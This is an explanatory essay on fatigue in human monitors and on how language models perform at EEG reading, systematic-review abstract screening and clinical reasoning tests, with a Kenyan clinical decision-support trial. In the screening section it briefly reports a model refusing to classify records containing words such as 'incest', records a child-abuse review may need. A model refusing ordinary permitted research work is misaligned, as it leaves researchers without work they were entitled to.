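The largest study of experts at work found no vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The share of cancers the experts detected did not change as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of at least 20 minutes.

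The experts raised fewer false alarms as a session went on, recalling 4.66% of women for further tests at the start but only 3.24% by the 200th woman. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that would mean 28,400 fewer recalls. The experts also got faster, cutting their average time per woman from 74 seconds to 55. Pairs of experts read some batches in opposite orders and both showed the same changes, so easier cases at the end of a session can't explain them.

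Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts' criterion became stricter, as in the low-prevalence effect, but that the cases they stopped recalling had only minimal signs of cancer. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a similar fall in false alarms and a 5% fall in detected cancers over the first 100 cases. A stricter criterion may therefore reduce cancer detection in some screening programmes but not in others.

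A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, whereas a skip on the clock is over in a second. The English readers also chose their own breaks. In a study of airport baggage screening, people who could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked detected as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes. The clock results apply better to jobs in which the equipment sets the pace. Hemmerich and colleagues cite declines in performance among people supervising automated cars and military surveillance systems. Supervising software agents as they work may be a similar job.

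### Fatigue over a working day

Psychologists agree that lack of sleep slows reactions and causes lapses, and that long, demanding work makes people feel tired. They disagree about whether ordinary decisions get worse over a normal working day.

The best-known evidence for such a fall is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings from Israeli parole hearings. The share in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to succeed, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner (2016) added that favourable rulings took longer, so judges who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would produce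 part of the pattern without being tired or hungry. *Behavioral Biases and Judicial Decision-Making in Brazil* also notes the dispute over case order. Given these objections, the study is weak evidence that fatigue changes rulings.

Medical studies conflict on whether decisions get worse later in the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* accepts that they do, and cites physicians who ordered different numbers of tests in the first and last hours of a shift. But the difference doesn't show which number was right, and different patients may arrive at different times. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* found no such effect in its own data, and criticises earlier work for relying on old records and being vague about which changes would count as fatigue. Among the English mammogram readers, false alarms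 were most common at the beginning of the day.

Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited store, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In an early experiment, people who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolate gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle. Hagger and colleagues (2016) coordinated a replication of a different depletion task in 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, and found an effect close to zero. Vohs and colleagues (2021) tested the theory again in 36 laboratories and found at most a very small effect. These experiments used short tasks, so they are evidence against the idea that a few minutes of self-control exhausts people, but they provide little evidence about the effects of eight hours of work.

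Wiehler and colleagues (2022) had participants do hard or easy mental tasks for more than six hours, nearly a working day, and periodically scanned their brains. The group doing hard tasks showed signs of more glutamate, a chemical messenger, in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in controlling attention and behaviour. They also increasingly preferred rewards that came quickly and took little effort. Glutamate build-up might make further mental control more effortful. But the study had only about 40 participants and did not alter glutamate levels to see whether people's choices changed. Another proposal involves the brain's reserves of glycogen, a stored form of glucose, but Hemmerich and colleagues say it needs more testing.

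### Language models reading brain recordings

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A recording can last all night, and a seizure may take up one minute of it. *EEGAgentBench* (Wu, Weng and colleagues, September 2026) tested 29 language models on such recordings. The models worked as agents with ten tools that could measure, for example, how strong the slow waves were in each 30-second stretch. They never saw the EEG trace itself.

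The sleep test used 197 recordings of 5.7 to 23 hours. The agent had to label each 30-second segment as waking, rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep or one of three other sleep stages. The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives each stage equal weight, so an agent can't do well by labelling everything as the most common stage. On a subset of recordings made at home, 28 of the 29 models scored lower on recordings of at least 20 hours than on those under eight hours. The median drop was 0.123, or 44%.

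The seizure test used 280 recordings of up to four hours, half of which contained at least one seizure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol missed the seizures completely in 49.3% of the recordings that contained them and raised a false alarm in 12.1% of the seizure-free ones. GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, missed the seizures completely in only 29.3% but raised false alarms in 96.4% of the seizure-free recordings.

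Suppose a hospital has 100 recordings, ten of them with seizures, and asks a doctor to review only those that a model flags. At these rates, GPT-5.6 Sol would flag about 16, including five of the ten with seizures. GLM-5.1 would flag about 94 and still miss three with seizures, so it would save the doctor almost no work. Both models' false-alarm rates would probably be lower in practice, because Wu and colleagues removed the easiest seizure-free recordings from the test.

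### Time, length or inability to read the signal

The benchmark doesn't test whether the drop on long nights is a vigilance decrement, although it looks like one. Such a test would require giving an agent the same stretch of EEG early and late in a job. Wu and colleagues compared different recordings and ran each model once on each.

The agents don't watch a recording from beginning to end either. GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed one 12.6-hour overnight recording in eight rounds of tool use. In a one-hour recording with three seizures, it found those at about 40 and 56 minutes but missed the one at 14 minutes. We would expect a tiring watcher to miss the later ones instead. This is only one case, but the model had picked out the passage at 14 minutes and misinterpreted it as patient movement.

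Performance declined as recordings got longer, though the tools may have caused some of the decline. They refused any request whose result would exceed 8,000 tokens. On the 12.6-hour night, GPT-5.6 Sol began with 30-second measurements, then switched to one-minute and two-minute ones, and used three-minute ones for eye movements. A three-minute average can't show which of its six 30-second stretches contained a change of stage. The agent could still have read the record more closely, because the benchmark allowed 999 tool calls, and seven calls of the size that had worked would have covered the whole night's brain activity at full detail.

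Long recordings also contain more time awake, which changes the mix of stages and could affect the score. An agent might also build on its own early misreadings, as with self-conditioning in the running sum, but nobody has tested that here.

Most of the shortfall has nothing to do with length. A drop of 0.123 that amounts to 44% implies a typical score of only about 0.28 on the shortest nights. The scores on other tasks also show how poorly many models read EEG:

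| Task | Length of recording | Median model | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify eye or muscle interference | 2 seconds | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Tell a seizure from normal activity | 24 seconds | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Tell two dementias and healthy ageing apart | 5 to 21 minutes | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Label sleep stages | 5.7 to 23 hours | 0.21 | 0.49 |

On the dementia task, where the recordings were short, the median model did worse than random guessing. The models did better on written questions about EEG, with a median score of 74%. They seem to be able to recall a good deal about EEG but not apply it to these measurements. On the sleep task, the five models with the lowest overall scores typically made no tool calls.

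### How human scorers and specialised programs compare

Wu and colleagues did not test people on the same recordings, but Rosenberg and Van Hout (2013) measured agreement among more than 2,500 sleep scorers in an American quality programme. Agreement was about 83% overall, but only about 63% for the lightest stage of sleep.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who both label most of a night as the commonest stage will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

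κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two scorers agree on 83% of a night and would agree on 30% by chance, kappa is 0.53 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.76. Lee and colleagues (2022) pooled studies of human scorers and also found a kappa of 0.76. In EEGAgentBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.49 and the next best model, Grok 4.5, scored 0.28. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.81 on the 12.6-hour night. It can therefore sometimes match a person, but a clinic needs it to do so on most nights.

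The comparison is rough because the recordings differ and people see the trace itself. The 29 models tested also did not include the newest ones, such as GPT-6 Astra. But the gap is large enough that the tested models probably could not replace human scorers in the same setup.

Specialised programs come much closer to human performance. Perslev and colleagues (2021) trained U-Sleep, a neural network for sleep staging, on thousands of labelled nights. On recordings that several people had scored, it performed about as well as the best human scorer. Unlike an agent, a program like this doesn't have to decide how closely to look at each part of the night.

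### Who should take the watch

A purpose-built detector is the best first choice for sleep staging, and for any other long monitoring task where the signal has a consistent form and labelled examples are plentiful. Its owner can also set its threshold to accept more false alarms if a miss would be serious. The detector still needs testing on local equipment and patients, because any fault will recur throughout the recording.

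Using a detector first also makes the human work less monotonous. Suppose 10 of 10,000 short stretches of a recording contain an event, and the detector catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. A person then has about 109 stretches to check, and 8% of them contain an event, compared with 0.1% in the full record. That should weaken the low-prevalence effect, though 8% is still low. The person never sees the tenth event, so someone should also check a random sample of the stretches the detector rejected.

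A general language model is a better choice when the record is text and the event is hard to define in advance. The council officer may want to find the few letters among 600 that describe a child nearly being hit by a car. No detector exists for this, and residents will describe it in many ways. As with the subject labels, each letter can go in a separate request, and the officer can test the model on letters she has already read. For brain recordings, the 2026 models might help describe passages that a detector has flagged, but they miss too much to decide which passages a doctor sees. Price is not the obstacle, since GPT-5.6 Sol's full run of 1,072 test items cost an estimated $724, or about 68 cents per item.

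People should do the monitoring when no reliable detector exists and a missed event would be serious, or when someone must act on unexpected events at once. If the equipment sets the pace, turns of 20 to 30 minutes with real breaks are a sensible starting point. If people can set their own pace, as the mammogram readers did, a compulsory break every half-hour may only interrupt them. A second reader is useful in either case, provided they decide before seeing the first reader's answer.

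## Screening abstracts for systematic reviews

Screening abstracts for systematic reviews is a large job in medical research that already relies on independent second readers. A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, such as whether stem cells help people recover from a heart attack, and work out what the studies show together. A database search may return thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. Reviewers read each title and abstract and reject those that clearly fail the review's written criteria, which might require a randomised trial in adults. They then read the full articles for the rest and decide which studies to include.

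The usual method has two people screen every abstract without seeing each other's decisions, which is slow. *Evaluating the relationship between citation set size, team size and screening methods* covers 156 reviews in which each abstract was assessed twice, and 29 of them began with more than 10,000 records. Keeping an irrelevant abstract wastes a few minutes on the full article, but a relevant study that both people reject is usually left out of the review permanently.

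### How many relevant studies people miss

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, published as *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020). The trial gave 280 volunteers from 60 countries 100 abstracts each, on either a drug topic or a public health topic, and compared their decisions with those of two published reviews. Volunteers working alone kept 86.6% of the relevant studies (sensitivity) and rejected 79.2% of the irrelevant ones (specificity). Pairs kept 97.5% of the relevant studies and rejected 68.7% of the irrelevant ones. Sensitivity here is a percentage, unlike the d′ used in the clock experiments.

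Reviews commonly keep an abstract if either of two people votes to include it, so a pair misses a study only when both reject it. If people's mistakes were unrelated, pairs would have missed 13.4% of the 13.4% that one person misses, or 1.8%. They missed 2.5%, so some abstracts mislead many readers. A second person still catches about four in five of the studies that the first one misses.

The volunteers had only brief training, and results vary widely between teams. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites an earlier analysis in which single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies (range 0 to 58%). It also describes two investigations of whether such misses matter: one found no change in the reviews' conclusions, and the other found substantial changes in three of six screenings.

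In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) found a higher error rate, 10.76% of decisions, across 25 reviews from one American centre. This figure counts every decision that differed from the final list, including cautious decisions to read the full article, so it isn't the share of relevant studies that reviewers missed. About 5.5% of records ended up in the reviews, and at least one of the two reviewers had kept each of those, so wrong rejections make up at most about 2.7% of decisions. At least about three-quarters of the errors were therefore decisions to keep irrelevant studies. The figure leaves out studies that both reviewers wrongly rejected.

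No study seems to have directly measured how screeners' accuracy changes through a session. Relevant abstracts are rare, so we might expect the low-prevalence effect, but screeners set their own pace, as the mammogram readers did. Speed is also hard to interpret, because someone working down a list ranked by likely relevance will speed up even if they stay careful. In a small timing exercise in *Applying machine classifiers to update searches*, the abstracts that software had ranked most likely to be relevant took more than 200 seconds each, and some of the least likely took about seven. *Research Screener*, which describes one such ranking tool, warns that people may also become complacent near the end of the list, but its tests didn't measure this.

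### How models compare

The strongest claim for models comes from otto-SR, a screening system built by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and others. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested it on 32,357 records from five reviews and treated the decisions the original reviewers made after reading the full articles as correct. otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers, and almost the same specificity.

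The human figure is surprisingly low, below that of single volunteers in Gartlehner's trial, even though people screened in pairs. Price (2025), in *Research Article (preprint)*, reproduces the abstract of the first version, which describes the human screening as a traditional dual workflow. The topics may have been harder, or the pairs may have had to agree before keeping a study. The original reviewers also had months to settle what their criteria meant. The result is better evidence that otto-SR did well on these five reviews than that it beats a good pair of people.

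In a later test on 12 reviews from Cochrane, the best-known publisher of systematic reviews in health care, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, and the original reviewers had found 64. People checked the discrepancies. Some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews, since the test also updated them, but the original teams may have missed others. If they did, tests that treat published reviews as the correct answers will count some of a model's good decisions as mistakes.

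Other researchers have fixed the correct answers differently:

- Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, used a Cochrane review of stem cells after heart attacks. When a leading model contradicted the review's label in all ten runs, two people looked at the abstract again with the models' decisions in front of them. They changed five labels. This tends to favour the models, because nobody rechecked the labels that the models agreed with.
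- *Dual-Model LLM Ensemble via Web Chat Interfaces Reaches Near-Perfect Sensitivity* used final decisions from 16 Cochrane reviews and kept an abstract if either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wanted it.
- Kwok, Wallbank and colleagues (2026), in *Automated approaches to identifying clinical trials based on title and abstract*, took the joint decision of trained staff as correct, so by definition those people made no mistakes. The two first readers had a kappa of only 0.48.
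- *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* used existing reviews of two liver-disease topics.

| Test | Material | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| otto-SR | 32,357 records, five reviews | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Fagerberg and colleagues, GPT-5 | 790 records, one review | 97% | 98% |
| Fagerberg and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same 790 records | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | 736 records, 16 reviews | 99.7% | 49.3% |
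| Liver-disease topics | Two topics | 82% to 93% | 95% to 99% |
| Kwok and colleagues, ChatGPT and Copilot | 10,793 physiotherapy records | 87% to 88% | about 83% to 86% |

Fagerberg's figures are for requests containing 100 abstracts each. In Kwok's test, older kinds of classifier trained on physiotherapy records were more accurate than the language models. Specialised programs were also better than language models at sleep staging.

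Nobody outside the project can rerun the otto-SR test because, according to the UBC Wiki, its developers had not released the system as of 2026. Results with other systems suggest that otto-SR's sensitivity doesn't hold for every topic. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* reports that sensitivity ranges from roughly 46% to 98% across published studies.

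Newer models were only slightly better at screening than older ones in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026), which compared eight new models with seven older ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0 is guesswork, the average score rose from 0.347 to 0.365. Scores differed more between reviews than between models. The reviews were in software engineering, where abstracts may be less standardised than in medicine, so newer models might have improved more on medical reviews.

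### Whether a second model is a second opinion

Two people screen well together because they mostly miss different studies. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) tested whether this is also true of models. The review was about what people's gaze means to others, and many abstracts mention eye movements without addressing that question. The review lead screened all 1,131 records, as did several models, and four trained students divided the same records between them.

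Individually, the lead, the students and GPT-5.4 were almost equal, each keeping 82% to 83% of the 316 studies that later proved eligible. Their combinations were very different:

| Keep a record if either wants it | Eligible studies missed, of 316 | Records kept, of 1,131 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review lead and students | 6 | 647 |
| Review lead and GPT-5.4 | 9 | 648 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 21 | 820 |
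| GPT-5.4, run twice | 40 | 548 |

The two runs of GPT-5.4 missed 40 of the same studies, compared with the roughly nine expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. Asking the same model again is therefore a poor substitute for a second reader. But the runs also disagreed about 94 records, 29 of them eligible, so a repeat adds some randomness.

The human results may overstate people's accuracy. The review lead alone judged which full articles were eligible, so the correct answers reflect the lead's own understanding of the criteria. The researchers read only articles that at least one of four screeners had kept, so they don't know about any eligible studies that all four missed. They also could not obtain 63 of the kept articles. These problems affect the comparison between people and models more than the comparison between two runs of GPT-5.4.

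Models from different companies can share fewer mistakes. In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) accepted a decision only when GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini Pro 1.0 all agreed, and passed the remaining abstracts to people. The models agreed on 82% of abstracts and, among those, wrongly rejected only two of 237 relevant studies. For most of the abstracts, however, the answer treated as correct was one research assistant's decision.

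Disagreement may also be a better sign of doubt than a model's own "unsure" label. Huotala and colleagues describe a test by Behrouzian and others in which GPT-5.1 found between 32% and 72% of the relevant abstracts, depending on the set-up. It did better when it had to reject doubtful abstracts than when it could mark them as unsure.

### An example with 5,000 abstracts

Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, 100 of them relevant, and a person takes one minute to screen each. Wang and colleagues use 0.9 minutes, and Figalová's students averaged 1.4. Setting up a model takes one eight-hour day.

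Two people make 10,000 decisions in 167 hours and, at the rate in Gartlehner's trial, miss two or three relevant studies. Screening with a model alone takes only the day of set-up. The model misses about three relevant studies at otto-SR's rate, but 17 at GPT-5.4's rate in the gaze review.

In the third arrangement, a person reads only the abstracts on which the models disagree. With three different models and Hilkenmeier's rates, that is about 900 abstracts, or 15 hours of reading. Suppose 20 of the 100 relevant studies are among them. The models would wrongly reject 0.8% of the other 80, which is less than one study, and one person would miss 13.4% of the 20, or between two and three. Most of the misses would come from the person, and a second reader would prevent most of them but add another 15 hours of reading.

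With two runs of GPT-5.4 and Figalová's rates, the person sees only 415 abstracts. Both runs reject the same 13 or so relevant studies, so the person never sees them, and the person misses about one more.

| Arrangement | Relevant studies missed | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 2 to 3 | 167 |
| One person | 13 | 83 |
| Model alone, otto-SR's rate | 3 | 8 |
| Model alone, GPT-5.4's rate | 17 | 8 |
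| Three models, one person on disagreements | 3 to 4 | 23 |
| One model run twice, one person on disagreements | 14 | 15 |

These rates come from different reviews, so we can't tell from the table which arrangement is best. The table does show that the choice of topic and models can matter more than whether a person reads the uncertain abstracts.

The hours leave out two large items, one of which is preparation. Kwok and colleagues spent 50 hours labelling 4,000 example records, and Hilkenmeier's team had people screen 471 abstracts before giving the models the rest. The team reports 1,458 human decisions instead of 5,028, but it counts only two readers for those 471 abstracts when three had read them. Counting all three gives 1,929 decisions, still a saving of more than 60%.

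People also have to read the full article for each irrelevant abstract that passes screening. At the specificity of Gartlehner's pairs, two people would keep about 1,530 irrelevant abstracts. Wang and colleagues allow seven minutes per reader for a full article, so two readers would spend nearly 360 hours on those articles. At otto-SR's specificity, there would be about 100 such articles and 24 hours of reading. High sensitivity is easy to reach by keeping half the abstracts. The pair of models that found 99.7% of relevant studies would pass on nearly 2,500 irrelevant ones if its specificity stayed the same, which would add 580 hours of reading.

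### What a fresh context removes, and what it leaves

Someone who has rejected 300 abstracts in a row may judge the next one less generously, or gradually apply the criteria more strictly. Sending a model each abstract in a separate request, as with the residents' letters, prevents this because the model never sees the earlier abstracts.

Screening many abstracts in one request can make a model miss more relevant studies, though some models still perform well. In Fagerberg's test, GPT-5 mini's sensitivity fell from 88% with 200 abstracts per request to 48% with 400, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still found 98% of relevant studies with all 790 at once. GPT-5.4 found 83% of the eligible gaze studies when it received about 100 records at a time and 67% when it received all 1,131 at once, although other differences between those runs could have contributed.

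Screening abstracts in batches sometimes works better than screening one per request. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 98% of relevant studies in batches of 200, but only 85% with one abstract per request. The instructions may explain some of this gap, because they required the model to include any report from a study it had already included. It can't follow that rule when it receives one abstract at a time.

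Separate requests also don't fix faults in the instructions. Suppose the criteria say "exclude studies of children", and the reviewers mean studies that enrolled only children. A model that takes the rule literally may reject every trial with patients aged 16 to 40. If 12 of the 100 relevant studies are trials of this kind, it would reject all 12, and a second run would probably reject them again. A person might make the same mistake twice and then ask a colleague what the rule means.

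Real errors cluster like this. The *Supplementary Online Content* to a comparison of four models reports three runs of Llama 3.3 70B on five clinical questions. The model missed 46, 43 and 42 of the 112 relevant studies for one question, but none of the 17 for another in any run. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) notes that three papers looked into why models had misclassified abstracts, and all three found systematic problems with their prompts.

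The problem often starts with the human reviewers. Hilkenmeier's three reviewers initially had a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.48, no better than Kwok's readers. After discussing and refining the criteria, they scored 0.82 on a new set of abstracts. They then rewrote the model's prompt 22 times before its decisions matched theirs well enough. However, when Huotala and colleagues rewrote unclear criteria, sensitivity improved only slightly.

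A model can also fail to screen a record for reasons unrelated to the criteria. Gemini Pro 1.0 refused to classify 15 of Hilkenmeier's records, apparently because they contained words such as "incest". Those could be the very studies a review of child abuse needs, so the software has to send refusals to a person instead of counting them as rejections.

### What Cochrane and its partners require

*Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* explains that, under Cochrane's guidance, two people should ideally screen abstracts independently, but one is acceptable if a team can't manage two. The guidance does require two independent people for the final decision on whether to include a study.

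Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence set standards for reviews in health, social policy and the environment. They issued joint rules on AI in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Under these rules, people must oversee any AI, and reviewers must fully report any use of it that makes or suggests judgements. Cochrane Canada's *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* adds that reviewers remain responsible for the research and for the decision to use AI, and that they must be able to show that using AI won't compromise the review's rigour.

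More detailed guidance followed in March 2026. Cochrane describes it as sorting uses of AI into five categories, from acceptable to unacceptable. One category allows a team to use a tool's output if they have tested the tool within the review itself and found it good enough, for example as good as people. Another requires people to check the output before use, which usually means reading all of it.

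Cochrane is also testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with its own review teams. It chose them from 48 submissions and expected results in the latter part of 2026. Cochrane says their selection is not an endorsement.

### What people still need to do

People have to write the screening criteria, because only they know what the review is for. They should also screen a sample independently before any model starts, because a disagreement between two experts usually reveals an unclear criterion with less wasted work than a failed run of 5,000 abstracts.

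In the example, that random sample of 500 abstracts would include only about ten relevant ones, which makes it a weak test of the model. A model that finds only 74% of relevant studies would still have about a 5% chance of finding all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team can strengthen the test by adding relevant studies it already knows about, preferably recent ones. *LLM4SCREENLIT* warns that a model's training data may include the material used to test it, which could make the model do better on old studies than on new ones.

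People should read the abstracts on which models disagree, and two people should read each one if a missed study could change the conclusion. They should also check a random sample of the abstracts that every model rejected. If 17 relevant studies lie among 4,800 rejected abstracts, a sample of 500 will contain fewer than two on average. But finding even one may lead to others, because errors cluster. For example, a reviewer who finds a wrongly rejected trial with patients aged 16 to 40 can search all the rejected abstracts for similar trials.

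Two people should still read the full article and make the final decision on whether to include a study. There are far fewer articles than abstracts, so the model saves less time at this stage, and a mistake directly affects the result that doctors use. Someone also has to sign the review and explain to critics why a particular trial was left out.

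## Uncertain diagnoses and an AI checker in Kenyan clinics

Someone screening an abstract has the whole text from the start, but a clinician begins with a complaint and a guess. Each new fact may strengthen the guess, weaken it or be irrelevant. The script concordance test measures how well people make these revisions, and researchers have used it to compare language models with doctors. Other researchers put a model in Nairobi clinics, where it checked clinicians' notes during patient visits.

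### A test of revising a diagnosis

Suppose a 58-year-old man has sudden breathlessness and a sharp pain in his chest when he breathes in. His doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. She then finds that one of his calves is swollen and sore. The examinee rates how this finding changes the likelihood of an embolism, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). Another item might replace the swollen calf with the removal of his appendix at age 12.

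The test has no ordinary answer key. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain that the score reflects how closely an examinee's judgements match those of a panel of experts. Under the usual rule, each answer earns:

credit = panel members who chose that answer ÷ panel members who chose the most popular answer

If ten doctors on a panel voted as below, the credits would be:

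| New finding | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swollen calf, votes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Swollen calf, credit | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Appendix, votes | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Appendix, credit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |

An examinee who answers +2 for the calf and +1 for the appendix scores 0.91 out of 2, losing 0.2 points for rating the calf too strongly and 0.89 for treating the appendix as relevant.

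Probability theory gives another way to judge these answers. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (share of patients with the disease who have the finding ÷ share of patients without the disease who have it)

Suppose the doctor initially put the chance of a clot at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If a swollen calf is three times as common in patients with a clot as in similar patients without one, the odds become 3 to 4, which is a 43% chance. A childhood appendix operation is presumably about equally common in both groups, so on its own it would leave the chance at 20%. However, the five-point scale doesn't specify whether a rise from 20% to 43% counts as +1 or +2.

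### How models scored

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues published the main comparison in *NEJM AI* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises it. McCoy's team gave ten language models 750 items from ten sets of questions, which came from several countries and medical specialties. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished that training).

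| Model | Reasoning model? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat the students on several question sets, but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* puts the models at the level of first- or second-year students. The models had done much better on multiple-choice medical exams.

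The models, especially the reasoning models, also chose −2 and +2 too often, and the models seldom chose 0. According to The Gateway, they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. The appendix would probably have changed such a model's estimate of how likely a clot was.

McCoy's team suggested that training models to reason step by step might make them less flexible when the evidence is uncertain. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) repeats the suggestion and calls the risk "premature commitment". That would fit the earlier finding that reasoning training made models less likely to abstain. But o3 is a reasoning model and scored best, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation.

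### Whether the panel is right

An answer can agree with a panel's and still be wrong. Fournier and colleagues say they infer good use of information from agreement. In 1980, most doctors would probably have said that stress made a stomach ulcer more likely and that a bacterial infection made no difference. An examinee who knew that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes many ulcers would have lost marks.

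The scoring can also reward answers that contradict each other. If five panel members say a finding makes the disease less likely (−1) and five say it makes it more likely (+1), both answers earn a full point. The scoring also favors attending physicians, because they have the same training as the panel and tend to share its mistakes as well as its knowledge.

Scoring answers against an expert panel is defensible because script concordance items deal with ambiguous situations, and for many of them nobody has followed enough patients to calculate the true odds. Partial credit at least records that experts disagree.

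The objection weakens some of McCoy's findings more than others. A model that rates the calf +2 may be using the scale differently from the panel, since nobody has defined where +1 ends, but 0 means the same thing to everyone. So the evidence that models react to irrelevant details is stronger than the evidence that they overreact to relevant ones.

Some researchers have changed the test. *ER-Reason* (2025) covers five competing diagnoses at once, using records of real emergency patients and the judgements of three emergency physicians. This is closer to practice, because a finding that makes a clot more likely usually makes a strained muscle less likely. Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, tried items that language models wrote and scored in place of a panel. That saves experts' time, but a high score then shows agreement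 with a model rather than with experts.

### Newer models

The ten models date from 2025 or earlier. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes the 750 items in a set of 30 medical tests and tests newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It ranks models by how often each beats the others across many tests, so a high rank doesn't show that a model has become better at revising diagnoses. In the same study, models tended to write more tokens on questions they got wrong, as they did on the coloured-grid puzzles.

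Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports on 21 models, up to GPT-5 and Grok 4. The models were getting better at naming the final diagnosis when given comprehensive information, but still did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information was lacking.

A study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues points the other way. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd criticizing the study, reports that in its one direct comparison, the model o1-preview scored 67% at diagnosing patients when they first arrived at an emergency department, while two attending physicians scored 50% to 55%. By the time the hospital admitted the patients and had full test results, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The same model scored 58% on the script concordance items, well below o3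 and below senior doctors. Suggesting a diagnosis from a short note and judging how much one more fact matters may be fairly separate skills, so a ranking on one may not hold for the other.

The most recent evidence comes from *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a test by the clinical software company Cortico of whether models flag urgent patients without flagging everyone. On 900 invented cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, and four other models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored too close to it to tell apart. GPT-5.2, which had led an earlier version of the test, scored 60.9. Leading models seem to have improved at this, but AI models, including some of those being ranked, wrote the reference answers.

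All these tests start from a written case. Narang points out in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that clinicians have usually tidied up such cases first. In a clinic, somebody has to find out that the calf is swollen before anyone can rate it.

### AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, which together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Clinical officers treat everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure.

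Penda had already tried two kinds of computer help. Reminders based on fixed rules raised compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%, but covered only some common conditions. In February 2024, Penda added a language model that clinicians could consult by clicking a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice.

The next version, AI Consult, ran automatically. Whenever a clinician finished filling in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sent the record so far to GPT-4o. The model replied with a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green meant no concerns and appeared as a tick. Yellow meant a moderate concern and appeared as a bell that the clinician could ignore. Red opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though they could leave their decision unchanged.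 Penda chose GPT-4o over a reasoning model because a reasoning model might answer too late to be useful.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this version that ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave it to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. For clinicians without the tool, the model ran silently and the software recorded the alerts they would have seen.

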